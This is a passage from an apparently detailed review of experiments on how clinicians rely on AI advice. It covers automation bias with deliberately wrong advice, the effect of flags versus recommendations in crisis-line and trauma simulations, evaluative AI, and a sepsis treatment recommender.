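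The ordinary model raised accuracy to 75.9%, or to 77.4% when the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. The biased model lowered accuracy from the baseline by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The biased model's explanations highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias, but most clinicians evidently did not recognize it. Two thirds of the participants had not known that patients' demographics could bias an AI model.

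*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports much larger gaps in accuracy between right and wrong AI advice. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to a BI-RADS category, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten AI categories were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the moderately experienced, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the very experienced.

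The AI's advice was a single category on a fine scale, and two careful radiologists may differ by one category without any AI. Some of the wrong answers would therefore have occurred anyway, but Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings of the same images to estimate how many. The differences between the experience groups are easier to interpret. All three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so experience seems to have helped mainly in noticing when it was wrong.

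### Experience and time pressure

Gaube and colleagues found a similar pattern, along with wide variation among people of the same speciality. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected all of it. Among the less specialised physicians, 42% were misled every time and 17% never were. Each physician received wrong advice on only two cases, so these figures are weak evidence of how consistently any individual follows it. Some physicians who were easily misled had good scores overall, so a hospital could not identify them from their general accuracy. None of the characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

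Unlike Dratsch's study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI that marked suspected aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% without the AI to 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each group had three readers, so one unusually stubborn or compliant person could have shifted these figures substantially.

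Inexperienced clinicians also stand to gain the most from correct advice, which complicates any plan to withhold AI advice from them. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines behaviour relevant to autism in a child's records and then suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. Twenty-one clinicians judged four real cases each, two with the software and two without. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Trainees accounted for the whole gap. They were right in 68.75% of decisions when the software was right and in none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians did slightly better when the software was wrong (66.7%) than when it was right (56.25%).

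The percentages imply that the trainees' zero comes from four decisions, and that all clinicians made only ten decisions with wrong advice. This is weak evidence of how often trainees follow a mistaken AI. Confidence stayed high whether or not the software was right. In Gaube's experiment, by contrast, physicians felt less sure of their wrong diagnoses, which would give them a reason to look again.

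Time pressure is the other factor commonly expected to worsen automation bias. The FDA assumes it does when it refuses to treat urgent decision support as something a professional can review independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Limited time did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

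The 7% looks low next to Dratsch's figures partly because, like relative self-reliance, it excludes experts who were already wrong before they saw the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier studies in other specialities, using the same definition, found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis that used a different measure and found that wrong decision support raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%.

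Tumour percentages also allow researchers to measure partial acceptance. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the AI and 1 if they adopted its figure. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's own first estimate, and more influence when time was short. Pathologists depended on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

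Rosbach and colleagues call this influence anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. But they note that a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Moving halfway towards a good AI's estimate is therefore not an error in itself. The greater damage under time pressure is better evidence of a problem, because the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate whether or not its advice was accurate.

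### Physicians who did not learn from patients' outcomes

Doctors see what happens to their patients, which should eventually reveal a bad AI system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

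In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 for everybody on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

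Because the physicians followed the labels, they also saw little evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated on average, too few to learn how such patients fared without the drug. In the second, they had somewhat more evidence, as well as 19 untreated patients in the other group, most of whom recovered. How strongly the labels influenced the physicians was unrelated to their general attitude to AI or to their rating of this system's reliability after the first experiment.

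Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a reasonable explanation for the physicians' deference to the label. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was experimental, and they are trained to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. Deferring at the start was sensible, but their final judgments of the drug, made after 60 outcomes, are harder to defend. The study recruited participants through Prolific, a recruitment website for online studies, and relied on them to report their own profession.

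The labels were also descriptive flags, yet they changed whom the physicians treated. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar effect in a simulation where trainees in breast imaging saw risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees identified the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit that estimate. The AI output in both experiments influenced management without recommending an action, but neither experiment tested a directive for comparison, which might have misled people more or less than the descriptive output did.

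### Dermatologists who ignored correct advice

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by trusting AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists in Germany, with an average of 15 years' experience, to classify 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers controlled when the AI was right.

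In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of them, a relative AI reliance of 10%. In the 569 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 487 times, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

The gain was small because the advice corrected only 139 answers and made 82 correct ones wrong, a net improvement of 57 in about 5,350 decisions. The dermatologists rejected correct advice that would have fixed another 1,245 answers. Had they adopted every piece of advice, they would have lost the 569 correct answers it contradicted but gained 1,384, and their accuracy would have risen by about 15 points. A warning to be more sceptical could have prevented at most the 82 errors that the advice introduced.

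Those proportions depend on how often the researchers made the AI's advice correct, so they do not predict what would happen in a clinic. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to trust machines too much. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task, and more experienced ones relied on the AI less. They had also committed to an answer before the AI gave one, whereas Qazi's physicians could read the recommendation first. Any of these differences might explain why the dermatologists trusted the AI too little and Qazi's physicians trusted it too much, but no experiment described here separates their effects.

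### From planted errors to the net effect

The table gives the share of advice that the researchers made wrong in each experiment, and the accuracy that followed.

| Experiment | Wrong or biased advice | Accuracy with good advice | Accuracy with bad advice | Unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, choice of diagnosis | 50% in one group | 90.5% | about 62% | not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | 30% | 79.7% | 19.8% | not measured |
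| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | 30% | 82.3% | 45.5% | not measured |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanations | 50% | 75.9% | 61.7% | 73.0% |
| Leroy and colleagues | 24% | 62.5% | 40.0% | 66.7% |

The 62% for Qazi's trial is inferred from the group averages without statistical adjustment, again assuming that errors affected only their own vignettes. Putting it into the formula for joint accuracy gives a rough estimate of the effect of rarer errors. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the physicians would choose the right diagnosis about 88% of the time, less than three points below their score with unaltered advice. The trial had no unaided group, so we cannot tell whether this is better than the physicians would have done alone. If they would have been right in 80% of these cases, the AI would improve their accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 36%. If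 they would have been right in 89%, an AI that was wrong one time in ten would lower their accuracy slightly.

In Jabbour's experiment, the ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, so clinicians would gain overall only if the model was free of such bias in at least 80% of cases. In Leroy's experiment, clinicians were less accurate with the software than without it, even when it was right. If that result holds, no improvement in the software would have made it useful, but the sample was small, and the overall difference between working with and without the software could easily have been due to chance.

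These calculations do not account for how doctors adjust to the quality of the advice they get. The planted errors may also occur in different kinds of cases from real AI errors. Researchers can put a mistake into an easy case that any doctor would have got right, whereas a real AI tends to fail where the record is misleading or the disease is unusual, and doctors often fail there too. Wrong advice does little harm when the doctor was about to make the same mistake. But a real error in a difficult case may be more plausible than an invented one, and harder to catch.

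Qazi's group ran a separate trial that compared physicians using GPT-4o, with no errors added to its output, with physicians who had no AI help. The Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), where Qazi is a professor, reports that 58 physicians took part, all with the same 20 hours of training. Those using GPT-4o scored 71% on average, against 43% for those using conventional online resources. This 28-point gain is twice the loss from planting errors in half of the vignettes, although the two figures come from different trials and the cases may not have been equally hard. However, Sánchez describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to the older GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' scores, which were 76% with it and 74% without.

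## Experiments comparing descriptions with recommended actions

Experiments with planted errors show how much accuracy clinicians lose to wrong advice, but most presented the advice in only one form. Few researchers have tested whether the form matters to clinicians by varying it while keeping the AI the same. In the best-known experiment that did, a biased model influenced clinicians when it recommended an action but not when it only flagged a risk. In a later one, clinicians were most accurate when the screen showed a recommended action.

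### Calls to a crisis line

For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. A mistake either way is serious, since a violent patient may injure an ambulance crew and the police may harm a man who is no danger.

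The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion while keeping the rest of the story the same. They then randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group decided without AI, and the other four received advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained to be either biased or unbiased. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, participants did not know that the model could be biased.

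The form of the advice also varied. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the first group saw a recommendation for it and the second group saw no flag.

Without AI, clinicians showed no detectable bias by race or religion. The table gives their odds ratios when they had AI advice, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

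| Odds of calling the police | Model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American compared with white men | Biased | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | Biased | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| When the AI favoured the police compared with when it did not | Biased | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| When the AI favoured the police compared with when it did not | Unbiased | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |

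Suppose a clinician who sees the biased model's recommendations would call the police for 30% of white men. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that she would call them for about 40% of African-American men with the same stories. With flags instead of recommendations, she would call them for about 32%. The odds ratios for following the advice differ more between the two formats. If she called the police in 30% of cases where the biased model favoured medical help, she would call them in about 55% of cases where it recommended the police, but in 27% of cases where it showed a flag.

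Non-experts responded similarly. Biased recommendations produced odds ratios of 1.55 for race and 1.72 for religion, compared with 1.02 and 0.83 for biased flags. Clinical training therefore gave no obvious protection against biased recommendations. Hammaad Adam told MIT EECS that an instruction to call the police leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves.

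### Equal treatment and accurate decisions

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed people to keep their original, unbiased decision-making. The evidence that clinicians followed the biased model less with flags is strong, because the two confidence intervals are far apart. The evidence that flags reduced the disparities is weaker, because the clinicians' intervals overlap for both race and religion. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. By a rough test using the published intervals, if the form of advice made no difference, a gap as large as the one for race would arise by chance about 25% of the time, and one as large as the one for religion about 3% of the time.

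A larger problem is that the experiment did not score decisions as right or wrong. A clinician who tossed a coin for every call would show no racial disparity, but she would send the police to many harmless men. Similarly, an unbiased model may still be wrong, equally often for each group. The experiment therefore measured neither joint accuracy nor over-reliance, since we cannot tell which of the followed recommendations were wrong.

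Flags also appeared to weaken the influence of the unbiased model. Clinicians' odds ratio for following it fell from 2.74 with recommendations to 1.57 with flags, although a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Among non-experts, the odds ratio fell from 2.87 to 1.18, and the intervals do not overlap. If the unbiased model's advice was mostly sound, participants who saw flags benefited less from it.

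With recommendations, clinicians followed the biased and unbiased models about equally, but with flags they followed only the unbiased one. Flags may therefore have helped them judge the advice better, not just follow less of it. Adam and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the biased model favoured calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call them that often. The difference between the two odds ratios, 1.57 and 0.87, is also only borderline statistically significant.

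The two forms of advice differed in more than wording. Participants who saw recommendations received one on every call, while those who saw flags received nothing when the model's output favoured medical help. The recommendations could therefore push people towards medical help as well as towards the police, and the odds ratio for following the advice combines both effects. The difference in responses is still striking, because the flag was unusually close to a recommendation for a description. Participants had orders to call the police if they expected violence, so they could infer from a flag for "risk of violence" almost exactly what the model would have recommended.

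Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the decision was "not strictly medical", though it resembles choices clinicians face, such as whether to restrain a violent patient. They also stated race and religion in the text, which may have triggered less prejudice than a name, a voice or a photograph would have. No direct replication appears to exist. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites the finding that prescriptive advice led to greater bias as its reason for showing physicians predicted outcomes instead of recommended treatments, but it did not compare the two approaches.

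Descriptions can also change decisions. In Vinas's experiments, meaningless labels of drug sensitivity changed whom physicians treated. *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury* reports a similar effect on neurosurgeons. They chose treatment for two hypothetical patients, either with or without an estimate of the patient's risk. In one scenario, 30% chose non-surgical treatment with the estimate and 13% without it. In the other, the shares were 45% and 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A risk estimate alone can evidently change a decision about surgery, though a recommendation might change it more.

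### Blood transfusions and brain surgery for injured children

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of decisions made by 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American hospital systems. Participants worked through 12 simulated cases of badly injured children, deciding whether to give each child a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical intervention. The researchers based the cases on real patients for whom at least one of these decisions had been difficult.

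Each case began with a recorded report, such as a trauma team leader would hear at the bedside. It lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to answer. Every participant worked under three conditions:

- In three cases, they had no AI support.
- In three cases, a screen collected the findings as the report mentioned them, highlighted abnormal ones and marked changes in vital signs.
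- In six cases, the same screen also showed risk predictions and recommendations for both decisions once the report had ended.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, of which nine were right and three were wrong. One participant had technical problems, which left 34 people and 816 decisions in the accuracy analysis.

Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* reports that participants decided correctly 55.8% of the time without support, 56.3% with information alone and 64.4% with information and a recommendation. After adjustment for case difficulty and other factors, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the recommendation as without support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone did not clearly help (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98).

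The most important comparison here is between information with a recommendation and information alone. The odds ratio was 1.44, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14 and a p-value of 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the recommendation had no effect. Without Mastrianni and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons, it would have been about 0.08. The result leans towards the recommendation but is compatible with no benefit. It also does not show that information alone is useless, since only 204 decisions were made under that condition.

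### Decisions made before the recommendation appeared

Participants often decided too early for the recommendation to help. In about half of all decisions, they chose an initial answer after hearing the information from the ambulance and the first vital signs, but before hearing the physical examination findings. In the condition with recommendations, they answered and moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared in 134 of 408 decisions (33%). Including these, participants chose an initial answer before seeing the recommendation in at least 85% of decisions in this condition.

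The timing also casts doubt on whether the recommendation caused the higher accuracy. The screen looked the same in both conditions until the report ended, yet the final answers participants chose before then were already more accurate in the condition with recommendations.

| When participants chose their final answer | No support | Information | Information and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
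| During the report | 56% correct | 55% correct | 64% correct |
| After the report | 55% correct | 65% correct | 68% correct |

The condition with recommendations had a nine-point advantage over information alone during the report. The recommendation had not yet appeared, so it cannot explain this advantage, though chance or differences between the cases might. The comparison is imperfect because the top row excludes participants who later corrected a wrong answer, but there were only 16 of them in the condition with recommendations. After the report, when only one of the two screens showed a recommendation, the advantage was three points.

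Some participants did benefit directly from the recommendations. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 15 decisions after a correct recommendation appeared, and from a right answer to a wrong one in only two after an incorrect one. An emergency physician reported stopping to reconsider after disagreeing with the AI, and found this useful even if the AI was wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that recommendations often served as a check on decisions participants had already made.

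But 12 of the 35 participants said they ignored the recommendations, either because the advice lacked nuance or because they did not know how the developers had trained the system. This helps to explain why joint accuracy stayed below 75%, the accuracy participants would have reached by following every recommendation. It may also explain why accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions with right and wrong recommendations. Wrong recommendations could hardly have misled the third of participants who never saw them in time.

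The experiment was small and compared different things from the crisis-line study. The information screen organised facts that participants were already hearing, whereas a flag for violence gives the model's own conclusion. The recommendation also came with a risk prediction, which the information screen lacked, so any benefit could have come from the prediction, the recommended action or both.

### Evidence for and against each option

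The information screen drew on computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal for evaluative AI. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that software should help people test their own hypotheses instead of giving them an answer to accept or reject. The software may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the rest to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspected heart failure, for example, could see which findings support that diagnosis and which point to pneumonia. This provides more information than a flag because it includes the evidence against the AI's leading answer.

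*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates evaluative AI on images of skin lesions, giving positive and negative evidence for several diagnoses. The paper presents a tool but no trial with dermatologists. The experiments comparing evaluative AI with recommendations have used lay participants and produced conflicting results.

In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features. Those who saw evidence for each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less than those who received a recommendation with an explanation, but they under-relied slightly more. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate the probability that four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 personal characteristics. Some received a recommendation, some evidence,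 some both, and some could click buttons to see the evidence for and against. A control group had no AI. Evaluative AI did not significantly improve the estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

The difference may be due to how much effort it took to see the evidence. In the house-price experiment, some evidence was visible from the start, whereas Kornowicz hid it until participants asked for it, as Miller's proposal recommends. People who do not click get no help. That would be a serious problem in an emergency department, where the doctor has even less time to look for arguments against her first idea.

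Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that overall accuracy might miss. They gave 290 lay participants sets of 16 words and asked whether the words contained a particular theme. Some participants received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some explored evidence without a recommendation, and a control group worked alone. Benk and Miller then separated people's ability to recognise a theme from their willingness to report one, using two standard measures:

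- Sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)
- Threshold: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of real themes that a person reports, *F* is the share of absent themes that she reports, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. This *c* is unrelated to the *c* in the formula for joint accuracy. Suppose one person reports 80% of real themes and 20% of absent ones, while another reports 60% and 8%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, so they distinguish real themes from absent ones equally well. But the second person's threshold is about 0.6, compared with 0 for the first, because she demands more evidence before saying yes.

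Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the conditions. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with working alone, and by 0.34 when they came with explanations. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller describe the lower threshold as a hidden bias, because it changes the mix of errors even if the total stays the same. In the crisis-line task, a similar shift might mean more unnecessary police calls and fewer missed threats.

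Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. The baseline threshold in their model was 1.16, far on the cautious side of zero, so recommendations moved participants closer to neutral. The gap between a plain recommendation and evidence alone was only 0.10, too small to establish a difference between those two designs. Participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

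### Predictions of nausea after surgery

Doctors in Utrecht compared a description with a recommendation in real patients, though in separate studies. The statistical model they used, described by Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, predicts a surgical patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. In a randomised trial, 79 physicians treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. In half of the trial, physicians saw each patient's predicted risk during the operation, without a recommendation on what to do. These physicians gave more preventive drugs than colleagues who worked as usual, but their patients were no less likely to be sick.

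The researchers then reintroduced the prediction with a recommended treatment. Prescribing changed substantially, and fewer patients had nausea or vomiting than in the period before. Physicians had said in interviews that a probability alone took effort to use, especially when they normally decided by intuition. With the recommendation, they no longer had to work out how many drugs a given percentage called for.

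These results favour the directive on a measure that matters to patients, but the second study was not randomised, so other changes over time could have contributed. Of the 42 attending physicians in that study, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which may have encouraged them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation probably caused the improvement, because both prescribing and outcomes changed in line with patients' predicted risk. Neither study included deliberate errors, so they provide little evidence about how physicians would have responded to a wrong recommendation.

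### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians do not agree on whether software should recommend an action. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their screen. Seventeen wanted it to show recommended interventions, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need the intervention, and 15 wanted the patient information used by the model. One physician said in an interview that a "medium risk" label would only make them ask whether the system recommended treatment.

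In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) heard a different view from seven intensive care doctors and nurses in Bristol. One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and preferred to see the data and decide. Participants thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". Another doctor would trust a list of factors supporting a patient's discharge more than a repeated statement that the patient could leave.

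Some of the doctors interviewed worried even about suggestions. The doctor who disliked recommendations also feared that a list of three options would stop him or her from thinking of a fourth. Clark and colleagues recommend wording that prompts independent thought, but they did not test whether this improves decisions. They interviewed no consultants, the most senior hospital doctors.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians tried an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis. Those who found it most useful weighed its output as additional evidence alongside their own assessment. Regulators hope clinicians will use suggestions this way, but these clinicians did so with directives. The reverse can also happen, when people treat a flag as an order.

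Participants in the trauma experiment preferred information with a recommendation to no support, but their rankings showed no clear preference between that and information alone. Several worried about over-reliance or about the legal consequences of rejecting a recommendation. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid than senior colleagues to go against the AI. Few had similar concerns about the information screen, which one participant called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that this confidence may be misplaced, because a summary can emphasise the wrong finding or leave out an important one. A description could mislead clinicians more easily than a recommendation if they check it less carefully.

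### Why both experiments can be right

Adam's and Mastrianni's results are compatible if recommendations generally influence clinicians more than descriptions do. Whether more influence helps depends on how the AI compares with the clinicians. In the crisis-line experiment, clinicians working alone showed no detectable disparity, so a biased model could only introduce one, and the less influential form of advice was bound to look better. In the trauma experiment, unaided participants were right 55.8% of the time and the recommendations were right 75% of the time, so greater influence was likely to raise accuracy. Similarly, in the invented sepsis example, the softer form did better when the AI was 60% accurate, and the directive did better when the AI was 90% accurate.

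The timing of the answers makes it doubtful that the recommendation caused the whole gain in the trauma experiment, but this explanation holds even if it caused only part. If the explanation is right, neither experiment supports a general rule about wording. A hospital that fears a hidden bias against some of its patients has some reason to prefer flags. If it has good evidence that the AI is more accurate than its doctors on the decision in question, patients may benefit less from a flag than from a recommendation.

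## Experiments comparing one recommendation with several options

FDA's guidance treats a list of options more leniently than a single recommendation, on the view that a list leaves the choice to the professional. The crisis-line and trauma experiments cannot test that view because they compared recommendations with descriptions. A direct test would keep the AI the same and change only how many treatments it names. The preprint *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. Physicians who saw one recommendation made the best decisions, even though the recommendation was usually not the best treatment. A trial with primary care physicians, conducted without AI, favoured several options.

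### An AI that looks up similar patients

The AI in the sepsis experiment advises on fluids and vasopressors. The researchers divided the records of intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, a public research database, into four-hour periods. For a new patient, the AI finds the 100 periods that most resemble the patient's current state. It groups these by the treatment given and calculates the in-hospital death rate for each group. It then recommends the treatment with the lowest rate.

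Doctors can give a diuretic (a drug that removes fluid), no fluid, up to one litre of fluid or more than one litre. They can combine each of these four options with no vasopressor, one or several, which makes 12 possible plans.

Suppose 40 of the 100 similar patients received up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, and ten of them died. Another 20 received neither treatment, and three of them died. The AI would recommend giving neither treatment, because 15% is lower than 25%. But doctors may have withheld treatment from patients who looked less ill, which would explain the lower death rate even if withholding treatment did not help. Sivaraman and colleagues compared patients with similar scores for organ failure, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because a record never contains everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

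They first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients it had not been trained on. Their method gave more weight to hospital stays in which the doctors' decisions matched what the AI would have advised, and scored the patients' outcomes. Survival counted +15 and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure during the stay. The AI's advice scored an estimated 2.97 points higher than the doctors' actual decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

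The advantage disappeared in complex cases. For patients with abnormal results in at least five of eight categories, such as kidney function and blood clotting, the AI's advice scored an estimated 2.98 points lower than the doctors' decisions. The interval around that estimate (−6.24 to 1.38) includes no difference, but the drop compared with less complex patients was statistically significant. Doctors had told the researchers that they most wanted help with complex cases.

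### One plan, several plans or plans to avoid

For the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote vignettes about six complex patients from the database. They supplemented the 12 plans on the grid with two to four conditional ones, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond.

Without seeing the AI's output, five experienced critical care physicians rated every plan for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). They discussed the 28 of 88 plans on which their ratings differed by more than three points. The researchers called a plan optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had between one and four optimal plans, and for some patients even these scored only 5.

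The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three forms of advice:

- Recommended Treatment named the one plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- Options to Consider named the two or three plans with the lowest risk, always including the recommended one.
- Options to Avoid named the one to three plans with the highest risk. The researchers hoped that physicians who were considering such a plan would think again.

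Each physician decided four to six cases. One of these, chosen at random, came without the AI's advice, to measure how well physicians did unaided.

| Condition | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with unaided (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10–2.58) |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72–1.63) |
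| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54–1.22) |
| Unaided | 47.1% | | |

In the main analysis, the only statistically significant difference between conditions was between Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12). The comparison most relevant to FDA's distinction, between one recommended plan and several, had an odds ratio of 1.56 and a p-value of 0.14. The p-value for Recommended Treatment against unaided decisions was 0.077. Both p-values are corrected for comparing four conditions with one another. Uncorrected, they would be about 0.03 and 0.02. The results lean towards the single recommendation but do not establish that it is better than several plans or no advice.

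These results are still surprising. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation did better than the AI alone and, if the difference is not due to chance, better than unaided physicians. Yet the recommendation was optimal in only about a third of decisions, which made the AI less accurate than the unaided physicians. If recommendations simply have more influence than softer advice, as the crisis-line and trauma experiments suggest, this one should have lowered physicians' accuracy.

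### Adapting poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by what they call advice adaptation, in which a physician who disagrees with a recommendation reconsiders the patient and moves her plan towards the AI's without adopting it. To look for this, they sorted decisions into three types. A decision was "mentioned" if it matched a plan the AI had named. It was "adjacent" if it matched such a plan on either fluid or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. All remaining decisions were "other".

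One of the six patients, named Deborah Walker, is a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia and sepsis. She is on a ventilator and already receives one vasopressor, but her blood pressure has dropped to 80/45. More fluid might raise it, but her X-ray shows shadowing across both lungs and the doctor can hear crackles, so fluid could also make her breathing worse. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were 18 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to add a vasopressor and avoid fluids.

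The AI had not recommended that plan, but one next to it on the grid. It might have been no fluid with only the vasopressor she already had. If so, the grid would look like this:

| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | Other | Adjacent | Other | Other |
| One vasopressor | Adjacent | Mentioned by the AI | Adjacent | Other |
| Several vasopressors | Other | Adjacent (the plan that gained 18 points) | Other | Other |

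A physician who had planned to give a litre of fluid might see this recommendation and look at the lungs again. She might then agree that fluid is a bad idea but still think that a blood pressure of 80/45 needs treatment. Her final choice would be one cell below the AI's plan. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians often accepted the AI's plan for fluid but changed its plan for vasopressors in this way.

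Another patient, Margaret Kim, has sepsis from a kidney infection and very low blood pressure after a litre of fluid. The plan that gained most, by 24 points, made the vasopressor depend on how she responded to fluid. The AI could not have recommended this plan because its grid contained no conditional plans. An adapted plan can therefore be better than both the physician's first idea and the AI's, so joint accuracy could exceed the ceiling on complementarity.

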